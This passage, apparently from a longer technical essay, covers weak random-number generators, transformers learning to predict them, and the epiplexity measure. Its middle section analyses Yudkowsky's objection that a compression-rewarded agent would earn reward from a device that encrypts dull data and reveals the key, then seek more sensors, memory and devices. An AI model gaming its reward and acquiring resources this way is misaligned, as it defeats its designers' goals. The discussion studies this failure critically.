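Even if one-way functions exist, an observer can still compress data with familiar kinds of structure, as ordinary software does with text and pictures. A program could also keep a catalogue of public hash functions and test every noise-like file for chains made with them, but it would miss chains made with any other function.

Goldberg and colleagues address the apparent conflict with the success of machine learning. They compare five general learning tasks, the easiest of which is to predict a hidden function slightly better than chance from random examples. The learner must succeed on average for every efficient way of choosing functions and examples. Secure cryptography rules out even this, because one such way is to choose a pseudorandom function with a secret key. But the result concerns functions computed by arbitrary Boolean circuits of polynomial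 size. Existing learning systems have not been shown to learn all of these functions or to break standard cryptographic assumptions. They only need to learn the kinds of structure that occur in their data.

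## Generators that were broken, and neural networks that learn to predict them

Most programs that need random numbers get them from fast generators that aren't based on a one-way function. For most purposes, the flaws in these generators don't matter. Finzi and colleagues point out that quicksort, a sorting method that can make random choices, has to run almost as fast on a good generator's output as on coin tosses, because a clear slowdown would be an efficient test of randomness. Any program that uses random numbers is an observer in this sense, and a weak generator is good enough for programs that don't depend on its flaws.

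To compare some well-known generators, suppose each fills a file of a million bits, stored as 31,250 words of 32 bits. The general-purpose compressor is a program like gzip, which replaces repeats of recent byte strings with short references and gives common bytes shorter codes. An informed observer describes the file in a language whose libraries already contain the generator, so a program that runs it takes about 1,000 bits. The file sizes that follow are calculated from these assumptions, not measured.

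### Linear congruential generators and RANDU

A linear congruential generator multiplies its last number by a constant a, adds a constant c, and keeps the remainder after division by a modulus m:

xₜ₊₁ = (axₜ + c) mod m.

A generator that multiplies by a = 5, adds c = 3 and keeps the remainder after division by m = 16 gives 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0 and so on when it starts from 1, and goes through all sixteen numbers before it repeats. An observer that knows m can find a and c from three outputs. The differences between 1, 8 and 11 are 7 and 3. Each difference is a times the one before, modulo 16, so 7a must leave a remainder of 3 after division by 16, and only a = 5 does. Then c is 8 − 5 × 1, or 3. The calculation is hardly any longer for a 32-bit modulus.

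RANDU, which IBM supplied in the 1960s, uses a = 65,539, c = 0, m = 2³¹ and an odd seed. The multiplier is 2¹⁶ + 3. Its square is 2³² + 6 × 2¹⁶ + 9, which leaves the same remainder after division by 2³¹ as 6 × 65,539 − 9. So every output follows from the previous two by a simple rule:

xₜ₊₂ = (6xₜ₊₁ − 9xₜ) mod 2³¹.

Programs usually divided the outputs by 2³¹ to get fractions between 0 and 1. If three successive fractions u, v and w are the coordinates of a point, the rule ensures that w − 6v + 9u is a whole number. It also lies strictly between −6 and 10, which leaves 15 possible values, each defining a plane. All of RANDU's points therefore lie on 15 parallel planes, and a simulation that uses triples as positions in space never samples the gaps between them.

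Whether an observer notices the planes depends on the plot and the viewing angle. A plot of successive pairs seems evenly filled, and a plot of triples looks like a shapeless cloud from most angles. George Marsaglia proved in 1968 that every generator of this kind has such planes, but with a modulus of about 2³¹, a better multiplier can spread the points over as many as 2,344 planes, which are much harder to see.

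The general-purpose compressor should shorten the RANDU file by only about 2 per cent. That saving comes from the lowest byte of each word, which takes just 64 of its 256 possible values, and from the unused top bit. An observer that has noticed the planes can store two numbers and the rule. An observer that recognises RANDU needs only the first number, which shortens the file to about 1,031 bits, roughly 979,000 fewer than with the compressor.

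### The Mersenne Twister

Makoto Matsumoto and Takuji Nishimura published the Mersenne Twister in 1998, and it became the standard generator in many programming languages. Its sequence repeats only after 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 numbers. Its state is stored in 624 words of 32 bits, but 31 of those bits have no effect, which leaves 19,937 bits.

Each new word depends on only three earlier ones. According to *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026), these are 624, 623 and 227 steps back, and the generator uses only one bit of the oldest. Before outputting a word, the generator scrambles it by combining it with shifted copies of itself. Each of these steps is reversible because it leaves some bits unchanged, and the others can be calculated from those in turn. An observer that reads 624 consecutive outputs can therefore undo the scrambling, recover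 the whole state and calculate all later output.

The general-purpose compressor saves nothing on this file. An informed observer stores the first 624 words, which take 19,968 bits, and a program that continues from them. The total is about 21,000 bits, a saving of 979,000. On a file of 624 words, the same observer would save nothing, because it would need the whole file to recover the state.

The file can be compressed further if the program that made it used a short seed. *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020) describes an attack on InstaHide, a scheme for disguising private images so that others can train neural networks on them. InstaHide's code took its random choices from a Mersenne Twister with a 32-bit seed, which allows at most 2³² starting states, however large the generator's state is. The attackers tried every seed, at about a tenth of a millisecond each,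 which would take a single processor five days. Finding the million-bit file's seed this way would reduce the file to 1,032 bits, and the same search would work on much shorter files.

Even an observer with no knowledge of the Mersenne Twister may detect a pattern in its output. Each output bit is the sum, without carrying, of certain state bits, so the successive values at each bit position follow a fixed linear rule. The standard Berlekamp–Massey algorithm finds such a rule from 2 × 19,937 = 39,874 successive values of one bit. The file has only 31,250 words, so it looks random to an observer that checks one bit position at a time in this way, but the same observer would find the rule in a file 28 per cent longer.

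### The fault in Debian's OpenSSL

Many programs use the OpenSSL software library to make cryptographic keys. Weimer (2008), in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, announced on 13 May that Luciano Bello had found that the random numbers in Debian's version were predictable. Ulen, in *Predictable random number generator in openssl*, forwarded the warning to the developers of Ubuntu, a system based on Debian. According to the warning, the cause was an incorrect change that only Debian had made, but other systems were at risk if they had imported weak keys. The earliest affected version listed in Debian's *CVE-2008-0166* dates from September 2006.

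The change removed nearly all the unpredictable material from the seed, leaving essentially only the number that Linux gives to each running process. By default, this number had at most 32,768 possible values. OpenSSL still mixed it using a cryptographic hash function, so the output would have looked random to a compressor or statistical tests.

An observer that knew OpenSSL's design but assumed a proper seed would have needed all million bits to store the file. After the announcement, the same observer could try every process number within seconds and store the file in about 1,015 bits, a gain of nearly 999,000 bits. The announcement described the flaw without revealing any seeds, but observers could use that description to find the seed of any affected string.

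### Ciphers in counter mode

Jax encrypts 1, 2, 3 and so on, a method that cryptographers call counter mode and that works with any good cipher. AES is the most widely used cipher, and nobody has published a shortcut for it like those for the other generators. The best known attacks on full AES with a 128-bit key are only a few times faster than trying every key. An observer that knows everything except the key stores a million bits, but would need about 1,128 if it had the key.

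The output differs from coin tosses in one known way. AES encrypts 128-bit blocks and never turns two different blocks into the same one, so no block of output repeats until the counter does. Blocks of coin tosses would probably start to repeat after about 2⁶⁴ blocks. An observer would have to read about 300 exabytes to notice the lack of repeats, and knowing about it would shorten the compressed data by less than one bit.

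### Transformers and linear congruential generators

People broke these generators by studying their designs. Recent experiments test whether a neural network can learn to break them from examples. Researchers train a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next number in many sequences from one family of generators. They then test it on sequences with constants that were not in the training data. Its weights are fixed during the test, so it has to infer the new constants from the numbers it has just read.

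Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, began with linear congruential generators that all had the same modulus. For a modulus of 2,048, a one-layer transformer was enough. For moduli up to 2³², they used two layers and about a million training sequences of 512 numbers each. The best network for 2³² predicted every number correctly once it had read enough of a sequence. The amount a network had to read grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus, so a modulus sixteen times as large required about twice as many numbers.

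The networks exploit repetition in the last binary digits of the numbers. In the sequence 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, the last binary digit alternates, the last two digits repeat every four numbers, and the last three repeat every eight. The 9 (1001 in binary) therefore has the same last three digits as the 1 (0001) eight places earlier. A predictor that copies those three digits only has to work out the first one.

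Tao and colleagues found that their one-layer network predicts each number mainly from the one that lies the largest available power of two back, copying the digits that must agree. It works out the remaining digits from other earlier numbers. When the researchers blocked everything except the most important earlier number, the network could still copy the low digits but could no longer work out the high ones. Its accuracy jumps at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it can first look back by the next power of two.

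A harder task was to predict sequences whose modulus did not appear in the training data. This required at least three layers. For moduli up to 2¹⁶, the researchers used networks with six layers and about 76 million parameters. In a smaller network that they analyzed, one component tracks the largest number so far as an estimate of the modulus. While this network was processing a sequence with modulus 2,048, the researchers replaced the component's output with its output from a sequence with modulus 1,024. The network then often predicted numbers below 1,024.

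The notation also affected how well the networks did. Networks that received the numbers in base 256 (2⁸) did better when the modulus was a power of two, and those that received them in base 243 (3⁵) did better when it was a power of three. The sequences were equally simple in both cases, but the matching base made the repeating digits easier to see. This is a small, measurable example of an observer's language affecting what it can discover.

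Only one of five networks trained on the largest modulus, 2³², reached 100 per cent accuracy and stayed there. Simple algebra gives the constants from three numbers in a sequence, but even that network had to read far more.

### Permuted generators

A permuted congruential generator, or PCG, updates a secret state by the same multiply-and-add rule, but hides this linear rule by scrambling the state and outputting only part of it. One small version has a 16-bit state. It combines the state's upper and lower halves into eight bits, rotates them by an amount set by the state's top three bits, and outputs the result. NumPy, a widely used numerical library for Python, uses a 128-bit version by default.

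The scrambling makes the output look much more random for a given state size. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, cite earlier findings that a linear congruential generator needs 88 bits of state to pass BigCrush, a demanding collection of statistical tests, while a PCG needs at most 49.

Transformers still learned to predict small PCGs with unseen constants. They could also predict severely truncated output. When a linear congruential generator with a 16-bit state output only the top bit of each state, a network predicted the 256th bit correctly 95 per cent of the time. The table gives the main results from both sets of experiments.

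| Generator | Network | Modulus | Numbers read | Accuracy with unseen constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congruential, modulus seen in training | 2 layers | 2³² | Up to 512 | 100%, in one training run of five |
| Linear congruential, modulus not seen | 6 layers, 76 million parameters | Up to 2¹⁶ | Up to 512 | At least 60% |
| PCG, one network per type | 4 layers | 2¹⁶ | 128 | Nearly 100% |
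| Three PCG types and truncated linear generators, one network for all | 4 layers | 2¹⁶ | 512 | Over 90% |
| PCG, one type | 4 layers, 52 million parameters | 2²² | 1,279 | 92.6% |

Tao and Barkeshli found that a network needs about ½√m outputs to reach 90 per cent accuracy, where m is the generator's modulus. This comes to 128 outputs for a modulus of 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for 2²². Nobody knows whether the rule extends to NumPy's 128-bit generator, but if it did, a network would need 2⁶³ outputs, or about nine billion billion. But in 2020 Bouillaguet and colleagues published an attack that recovers this generator's state from 64 outputs, in at most 20,000 hours of processor time.

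Tao and Barkeshli describe their networks as going beyond such attacks, which need to know the multiplier and the modulus in advance. The networks did not need to know the multiplier, but the modulus and the scrambling stayed the same throughout a network's training on one type of PCG, so it could learn them from hundreds of millions of examples. An exhaustive search could also break generators this small. Tao and Barkeshli estimate that about five outputs contain enough information to identify the constants and the state. For a modulus of 2²², checking every possibility takes about 10¹⁷ operations, or a day and a half at a trillion operations per second.

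The trained network needs 200 times as much data but far less computing per sequence. It takes fewer than 10¹¹ operations to read a sequence, according to the paper's formula. Training it took about 10¹⁹ operations, so training saves computing overall only for an observer that has to predict about a hundred sequences or more.

The network is also a very long description of what it has learned. Its 52 million parameters take up 832 million bits at 16 bits each, while a person could write the generator as a program of about a thousand bits. With a predictor that is right 92.6 per cent of the time, an observer can store an 11-bit output in about 1.2 bits. If the observer had to count the network's length, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber require, it would have to compress around 85 million outputs before it saved anything.

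The evidence on the Mersenne Twister is weaker. Li and Zeng (2025), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, prove that a transformer with 17 layers could carry out the algorithm step by step, but this doesn't show that training would find the right weights. They also trained a network that reached nearly perfect accuracy on Mersenne Twister output, but they measured this on the training data, where a network can succeed by memorising. *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* describes a different neural network, whose weights picked out the three earlier words on which each new word depends. This network had rediscovered the known formula and was no faster to use than the formula itself.

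### What a failed attack shows

A network that cannot predict a generator may need better training. Tao and Barkeshli trained a network on a generator with a modulus of 2²⁰, and after 75,000 training steps it was still only 4 per cent accurate at the 640th output. They then started from a network already trained on a smaller modulus and mixed a few of the easier sequences into the early training. Accuracy at the same position rose to 97 per cent. The generator was the same in both cases, so the first network's low accuracy was not evidence that the generator was secure.

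The failures of human experts are better evidence of security, because many of them have tried for decades to break AES. But they can only try the methods they know. Debian's generator was just as weak before its flaw was announced, and tests of its output alone were unlikely to reveal that. Nobody can prove that a generator is secure while the existence of one-way functions remains a conjecture. Tao and Barkeshli leave cryptographically secure generators to future work.

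The final table compares the generators for three kinds of observer, using a million bits of output from each generator. For the cipher, it records only that nobody has published a better method.

| Generator | General-purpose compressor | Observer that knows the method but not the seed | What that observer needs | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANDU | About 980,000 bits | 1,031 bits | One output | Can predict similar generators |
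| Mersenne Twister | 1,000,000 bits | 21,000 bits, or 1,032 if the seed is short | 624 outputs, or a search through 2³² seeds | Have rediscovered the recurrence |
| NumPy's 128-bit PCG | 1,000,000 bits | About 1,255 bits | 64 outputs and up to 20,000 processor hours | Can predict versions with up to 22 bits of state |
| Debian's OpenSSL, 2006–2008 | 1,000,000 bits | 1,015 bits | Knowledge of the fault and up to 32,768 trials | Not tried in these experiments |
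| AES in counter mode | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | The 128-bit key, which would reduce the file to 1,128 bits | Not tried in these experiments |

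## A device that encrypts data and then reveals the key

An agent that controls what it observes can find or create data that it expects to compress later. Schmidhuber designed his agents to do this. One part of the agent compresses its history, while another chooses actions and earns a reward for each bit saved. Schmidhuber expects such an agent to find or create jokes, songs, paintings and scientific observations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected that the agent could earn far more reward from a machine that encrypts monotonous data and then reveals the key.

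Yudkowsky raised the objection in the question session after Schmidhuber's talk at the Singularity Summit in New York on 3 October 2009. Schmidhuber's page links to a 40-minute video of the talk, but the usual accounts of the exchange are Yudkowsky's own later ones. He retold it at Stanford on 5 May 2016, in a lecture transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*. He recalls agreeing that science helps an agent compress its environment, then describing a machine that would earn the maximum reward by encrypting streams of 1s and 0s and then revealing the key.

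In *Unforeseen maximum*, Yudkowsky adds that the machine is outside the agent and generates its keys internally, and that the data it encrypts are highly regular. If the agent chose the key itself, it would know the key from the start and gain nothing when the machine revealed it. The data must be regular because coin tosses would be no easier to compress after decryption.

According to Yudkowsky, Schmidhuber presented his idea as the best and most moral goal for an AI. The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the talk live, describes a theory of curiosity, art, science and humour, with examples such as a bored robot in a dark room and artists who capture a famous face in a few lines. Neither that coverage nor an attendee's summary in Discover mentions a proposal for a moral AI or the exchange with Yudkowsky, but both are too brief for the omission to prove much. Schmidhuber's written formula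 also leaves room for other goals, because it combines the reward for compression with external rewards such as food.

### One bit saved for every bit observed

Suppose the device encrypts a terabyte of 1s (8 × 10¹² bits) using AES in counter mode with a random 128-bit key. At a gigabyte a second, the transmission takes about 17 minutes. Without the key, the agent finds no pattern and stores every bit. Then the device reveals the key. If the agent already has a program for AES, it can now replace the whole transmission with the key and a note that the message was a terabyte of 1s. These take about 200 bits, so the agent saves nearly one bit for every bit it observed.

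No source of data can do better. An agent that can store data verbatim never needs noticeably more than one bit for each bit it receives, and no description is shorter than zero bits, so its total gain over a lifetime is at most about the number of bits it has received.

Science falls well short of this ceiling. Suppose an instrument records each reading in 32 bits, of which the last ten are measurement noise. Even a perfect law can save only 22 of the 32 bits, or about 0.69 bits per bit observed. The law also produces a gain only on readings the agent stored before discovering it. Later readings take fewer bits from the start and add nothing to the gain, so the lifetime average falls towards zero unless the agent keeps making discoveries. The device can keep the average close to one by using a fresh key every 17 minutes. In a year it would send about 31,600 terabytes, and the agent could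 store all the keys in about half a megabyte.

The agent would gain less if the device encrypted something worth reading. Suppose the message is a terabyte of text that the agent can compress from eight bits per character to one. A trillion bits would remain after decryption, so the gain would be only seven-eighths of a bit per bit observed. The gain is greatest when data that look like noise at first turn out to contain almost no information.

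An agent that uses the device receives real data and later needs fewer bits to store them. Defenders of Schmidhuber might object that it is tampering with its own reward, which AI researchers call wireheading, but it leaves its reward counter alone. Overwriting the counter would be wireheading, and that would be a problem for almost any theory of motivation. Schmidhuber's theory also allows the agent to make its own data, since he explains art in the same way. He describes an artist who earned his reward by working out, after thousands of frustrating trials, how to draw a figure with fractal circles.

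Deliberately forgetting a key and then relearning it would be closer to cheating, but the agent would earn nothing under the formula because the loss from forgetting would cancel the gain from relearning. The device avoids this loss by sending new data each time.

### Searching for the key

In a variant from an online forum, nobody reveals the key. Someone creates AES keys in which only the first k bits are random and the rest are zero, and uses each key to generate a few terabytes of data. The observer has to find the key by trying all the possibilities. The game can repeat forever with the same cipher and a new key each time. Because someone else supplies the data and the observer has to work for the reward, the charge of tampering is even harder to make.

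If k is 40, there are about 1.1 trillion possible keys. An agent that tests a billion keys a second needs at most about 18 minutes to find the right one, roughly the time a terabyte takes to arrive. It can search while the data is still arriving, because the first few blocks are enough to test a key. Once it finds the key, it can predict the remaining data and never has to store it in full. Its gain comes only from the bits that arrived before it found the key.

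| Random bits in the key | Longest search | Average gain on one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 millisecond | 4 million bits |
| 40 | 18 minutes | 4.4 trillion bits |
| 60 | 37 years | 8 trillion bits, after about 18 years |
| 128, disclosed at the end | None | 8 trillion bits |

The agent gains nearly twice as much when the device reveals the key at the end as it does from the 40-bit search, and with no effort. The 20-bit search could also reach the ceiling if the agent could ask for a new key as soon as it found the last one, because it would then save almost every bit it received. The gain depends on how much data arrives before the agent has the key, regardless of how hard the key was to find.

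Ignoring running time would remove nearly all of this gain, because the agent could store a search program like the one Looks described for Rayhawk's example. But it would also remove much of the gain from science. An astronomer's agent could store just enough readings to single out the right law, along with a program that tests every possible law against them. It could then count the predictable part of all its other readings as already compressed, so discovering the law would save very little further space.

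The compression gain grows with the length of the message even when the puzzle stays the same. A thousand-byte message and a terabyte message can have the same key and take the same number of trials to break, but the gains differ by a factor of about a billion. So even if such puzzles are interesting, and people do break ciphers for pleasure, that doesn't explain the size of the gain.

In the forum discussion, one participant contrasted pseudorandom numbers with Chaitin's omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually halts. In principle, the first n bits of omega are enough to work out which programs of up to n bits ever halt. Many famous mathematical conjectures depend on such a question, because a program can search for a counterexample and halt only if it finds one. The n bits of omega would therefore replace a table of more than 2ⁿ answers, which is about the same saving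 as when Rayhawk's n-bit seed replaces 2ⁿ bits of pseudorandom data. Mathematicians would treasure the table of answers and have no use for the pseudorandom data, so the number of bits saved can't explain the difference. (Nobody could actually fill in the table this way, because the calculation would take far too long for any computer.)

### After the first round

In the first round, the agent may have to learn the cipher as well as the key. By the second round, it knows AES and how the device works, but it still can't compress the next terabyte until it has the next key. Then it saves almost eight trillion bits again. Schmidhuber says that a pattern becomes boring once the compressor gets used to it, as with a piece of music played fifty times in a row. The agent gets used to the cipher in this way, but that alone doesn't let it compress each new terabyte.

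Schmidhuber also gives a stricter description, in which interesting music contains previously unknown but learnable "types of regularities". A fresh key is not a new type of regularity, so by this description only the first round would be interesting. The formula, however, depends only on the number of bits, whatever the type of regularity.

One could revise the formula to pay the agent only for general methods it learns. Schmidhuber's reward, in the form that Looks gives it, already comes close to this under one interpretation. The reward at each step is

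C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1)).

Here h(≤t+1) is the agent's history including its newest observation. The agent's compression program is p(t) before it learns from that observation and p(t+1) afterwards. C measures the resources a given program needs to encode the history. Both programs therefore encode a history that already contains the key.

After the first round, the gain from the device depends on what the designer counts as part of the compressor. If p(t) tries every 128-bit string it encounters as a key to earlier data, it decrypts the terabyte as soon as the key appears, so p(t+1) compresses the data no better and the gain is zero. If p(t) is only a stored description of past data, to which the agent adds each new observation, it still holds the terabyte in full after the key appears, and the gain is nearly eight trillion bits.

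An agent with the key-testing routine would earn more reward only if the device changed its cipher. The device could invent a new cipher each time and build a random 10,000-bit table into it. Such a table could count as part of the method or as a very long key. Learning it would be more like learning a method if the device used it for a thousand files rather than just one. A rule that rewards the agent only for learning methods therefore has to specify how often the agent must be able to reuse what it learns.

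Such a rule could also exclude too much. A compressor that tried running every program it read would get no reward from a physics textbook, because its old version could already use any law the book spelled out.

Counting the length of what the agent learns, instead of the total bits it saves, would reduce the device's score from eight trillion bits to about 10,000 for each new cipher. Finzi and colleagues take this approach with a measure called epiplexity. Herrmann and Schmidhuber count a new object as interesting in context only if it shares structure with the agent's history. This condition would have a similar effect, because each new terabyte shares only the cipher and the monotonous message with the earlier ones, and together these take at most a few thousand bits to describe.

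On his page, Schmidhuber doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection. Looks thanks Schmidhuber for discussing his paper, so Schmidhuber probably knew about Rayhawk's example by 2010, but Looks doesn't record how he replied.

### Weighting data by importance

Looks proposes importance weights that are zero for pseudorandom sequences and positive for knowledge from books and images of human faces. He concedes that this is less elegant than the original principle, but thinks it may be more practical. He also thinks it is true of people. In his view, even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they are grounded in bodily experience.

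The weights already include the values the theory was meant to explain. If they reflect that people care about faces, compression can explain at most which faces hold people's attention and for how long.

The weights are also hard to apply. Suppose the device encrypts a million copies of a one-megabyte photograph of a face. The terabyte looks like noise until the agent decrypts it. Because a picture of a face has a positive weight, the agent is then rewarded for compressing the data to about eight million bits, a saving of 99.9999 per cent. A designer could prevent this by setting the weight before decryption, with zero for anything that looks like noise, but then a codebreaker would get no reward for deciphering a real letter. Otherwise the designer has to separate the savings due to the photograph from those due to the cipher, which is as hard as telling methods from keys.

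Looks also points out that people discount future rewards hyperbolically, valuing a reward roughly in proportion to 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay. Someone who discounts this way will take 10 points now over 15 points one step later, because the 15 are worth only 7.5 now. Ten steps earlier, the same person would have preferred the 15, which were then worth 1.25, compared with 0.91 for the 10. Such people tend to spoil long pleasures by taking the quick part first. Looks therefore suggests that people prefer works that release their compression progress gradually, even when the total is smaller.

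This might explain why a single key that unlocks a terabyte would give people little pleasure. But the device could divide the terabyte among a thousand keys and reveal them at any pace, and the data would probably still not be enjoyable.

### Human interest and goals for machines

The device may be a counterexample to Schmidhuber's theory of human interest, a reason not to use his formula as a machine's goal, or both, but each conclusion needs a separate argument.

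A person who watched 17 minutes of static and then received the key would no doubt be bored, as the formula implies. The key would save the computer eight trillion bits, but it would not shorten the person's own description of the static, because nobody can memorise a terabyte or run AES in their head.

A fair test on people would need secrets they can use. The first 40 decimal places of 1/97 look random, and someone could memorise them with some effort. Learning that they come from 1/97 would reduce the 40 digits to two digits and a method, and many people would enjoy that. Later rounds could use fractions such as 1/61 and 1/109, which also look random over 40 places. Each round would save nearly as many digits as the first, but most people would probably be tired of the test by the tenth.

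If so, the formula is wrong about people even when they can compress the data themselves. That is still a guess about how they would feel, and so is the claim that the forum game would please no one.

The formula can fail as a goal for a machine even if it describes human curiosity perfectly, because people have other needs and few could build the device. Yudkowsky calls this problem an unforeseen maximum. A designer thinks of several things the machine might do, sees that art and science score highest among them, and approves of both. The machine searches a larger set of options that includes the device, which scores higher but is worth much less to the designer. Yudkowsky suggests that designers overlook such options because people tend to look for plans they would find attractive. His argument requires only that the machine can build the device and that nothing else scores higher.

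Once an agent is saving almost one bit per bit observed, it can increase its reward only by receiving more data, so it has a reason to acquire faster sensors, more memory and more devices. External rewards may not restrain it, because the simplest version of Schmidhuber's formula adds them to the reward for saving bits. If the agent gets eight billion points a second from the device and a thousand from a meal, it has little reason to eat except to keep using the device.

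Banning ciphers might only lead the agent to use a close substitute, such as a chaotic simulation with a secret starting point. In a similar example from the lecture that MIRI transcribes, programmers penalise an AI for giving people heroin to make them smile, and it turns to the brain's own opiates instead. Giving the agent a modest target may not help either, because it could reach that target in the same way. An agent told to save a billion bits and then stop would need only an eighth of a second of data from the device.

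In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an e-mail interview that was online by September 2011, Schmidhuber says that attempts to ensure there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". He expects many users to give self-improving AIs goals of their own, often in conflict with human goals. This prediction about users leaves open whether compression progress would be a good goal to choose.

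The danger also depends on what the agent can do. An agent in a simple simulated world may have no way to build an encrypting device, so it might explore and learn as its designer hoped. Its good behaviour there would be only weak evidence that a more capable agent with the same goal would behave well too.

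## Epiplexity: separating structure from noise for a time-limited observer

With the revealed-key device, an agent can earn a large reward while learning almost nothing it can use again. In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure of what an observer learns instead of how many bits it saves. They describe data in two parts, a model and the bits that the model cannot predict. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the length of the model, and time-bounded entropy is the expected number of remaining bits.

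Suppose the instrument with 32-bit readings and ten bits of noise follows a falling ball. The table compares three models the observer might use.

| Model | Length of model | Bits left per reading | Total for 1,000 readings | Total for 10,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bit is a coin toss | 40 | 32 | 32,040 | 320,040 |
| Simple law of falling | 600 | 10.5 | 11,100 | 105,600 |
| Law with air resistance | 3,000 | 10 | 13,000 | 103,000 |

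With 1,000 readings, the simple law gives the shortest total, so the epiplexity is 600 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 10,500. With 10,000 readings, the better law saves more bits than its extra length adds, and the epiplexity rises to 3,000 bits. An observer too slow to calculate air resistance would keep the simple law no matter how many readings it had.

For the exact definition, let X be random data of n bits and let T be a limit on running time. A model is a program P that can do two things within T(n) steps: calculate the probability P(x) that it gives to any string x, and generate random strings with those probabilities. A code matched to P uses log₂ 1/P(x) bits for x. Let P* be the program that minimises

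|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where E is the average over X. (In a tie, P* is the shorter program.) Then

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

are the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy. Schmidhuber's two boring cases both have low epiplexity. White noise needs only a very short model, which leaves everything over, and a dark room needs only a short model, which leaves almost nothing.

### From single strings to distributions

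Moshe Koppel introduced an ancestor of this measure, called sophistication, in 1988. It applies to single strings and has no time limit. In a simple version, the sophistication of a string x is the complexity of the simplest set A in which x is a typical member, meaning that K(x|A) is within a few bits of log₂|A|. For a string of coin tosses, the set of all strings of that length works. For "01" repeated a million times, the set can contain that string alone. Both sets are easy to describe, so both strings have low sophistication.

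An observer without a time limit can tell pseudorandom data from noise. The earlier generator has a 4,000-bit program and a 128-bit seed. The program describes the set of possible outputs, and the output for a random seed is a typical member of that set. The unlimited observer therefore finds at most about 4,000 bits of structure and 128 bits of randomness in a string that looks like a million bits of noise to a time-limited observer.

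There are also few known examples of highly sophisticated strings. Chaitin proved that every system of axioms has a limit L above which it cannot prove the complexity of any particular string to lie. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits. So although highly sophisticated strings exist, nobody can prove that a given string is one of them.

Simply adding a time limit to sophistication makes it useless. Koppel's version describes a string by a program and an input, counts only the program as structure, and requires the program to halt on every input. This rules out a universal interpreter, which would otherwise be a short program for every string, with all the content in the input. But an interpreter with a timer always halts. Once the definition compares description lengths with K^t instead of K, the timed interpreter's description of any string is short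 enough to qualify, so every string has almost no sophistication.

Finzi and colleagues avoid this by defining epiplexity for a distribution. Let X be the generator's million-bit output for a random seed. A model of X has to work for every seed. The 4,128-bit program with one seed built in describes one output perfectly, but it gives every other output a probability of zero, and therefore an infinitely long code.

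One candidate model runs the generator on a random seed, so each possible output has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸. This generates strings quickly, but calculating the probability of a given string requires determining whether any seed produces it, which no efficient program can do for a good generator. The time limit on calculating probabilities therefore excludes this model.

*The program is still there* (2026) gives an example of the problem with single strings. If one-way functions exist, an efficient program can produce random N-bit targets that each have a fast program of about √N bits, but no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of N/2 bits. A million-bit target would have a fast program of about 1,000 bits, but finding even a 500,000-bit one would be infeasible.

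When X is always the same string, epiplexity has the same problem as K^t, because it ignores the time needed to find the program that prints the string. For example, the best model of the hash chain that starts from zero is the 4,000-bit program that prints it. The chain therefore has an epiplexity of about 4,000 bits, even for an observer that doesn't know about hashing. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) makes a milder, more general version of this criticism, which is that epiplexity measures the structure available in principle but not the resources needed to learn it.

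### Almost no structure in pseudorandom data

Suppose a generator G stretches a k-bit seed to n bits, and no efficient test can tell its output from coin tosses with an advantage greater than ε(k). Theorem 9 in Finzi and colleagues' paper gives, for observers limited to polynomial time,

n − 2 − nε(k) < H(G(U_k)) ≤ n + c and S(G(U_k)) ≤ c + nε(k),

where c is a constant. For a secure generator, nε(k) soon becomes negligible. The output then has nearly n bits of time-bounded entropy and almost constant epiplexity.

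The proof turns any efficient model P into a series of tests, one for each number t. The test outputs 1 if P would save at least t bits on the string, that is, if P gives it probability at least 2^(−(n−t)). Probabilities add up to one, so at most 2^(n−t) of the 2ⁿ strings can pass. A string of coin tosses therefore passes with probability at most 2^(−t). The generator's output passes with probability at most 2^(−t) + ε(k), since otherwise the test would break the generator.

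The average saving is at most the sum of these pass rates over all t from 1 to n. That sum is less than (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) + nε(k), or about one bit, so no efficient model can encode the data in much less than n − 1 bits on average. The coin-toss model has a total of n + c bits. A model that saves at most about one bit can therefore be at most about one bit longer than the coin-toss model before its total is worse.

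Such tests can use the model P itself as their hint, so the theorem holds even for observers that know the generator's code, as long as the seed is secret.

### A weak guarantee of structure

Theorem 10 shows that epiplexity can grow without limit, again assuming that one-way functions exist. It uses a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The key is fixed, and X is a random input followed by the function's output. A model that stores the key predicts the output perfectly. Each short model without the key does well for only a negligible share of keys, and there are few short models, so for some key none of them does well and the best model must be long.

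The theorem guarantees only that the epiplexity grows at least as fast as a constant times log n, and log₂ n is about 43 for a terabyte. The bound is low because the number of models doubles with every extra bit of length, while the proof assumes only that each model's share of keys is negligible. If the share fell exponentially with the length of the key, the same argument would give a bound proportional to n. (This extension is a new calculation.) Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that logarithmic growth is far slower than the growth they estimate for natural data, and that the proof does not identify a suitable key.

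In this example, the long part of the model is a key, which may look like coin tosses. Epiplexity counts the key as structure because it helps predict many outputs, whether or not it has a pattern of its own.

### Estimating model length from training

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as models. Counting every stored weight would greatly exaggerate what a network has learned, especially if it is large and has seen little data, so they instead estimate the length of a description of its training.

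The simpler estimate is called prequential. A network predicts each piece of training data Zᵢ before learning from it. Its loss is the number of bits it needs for that piece. If Pᵢ is the network at step i and P_M is the final network, the estimate is

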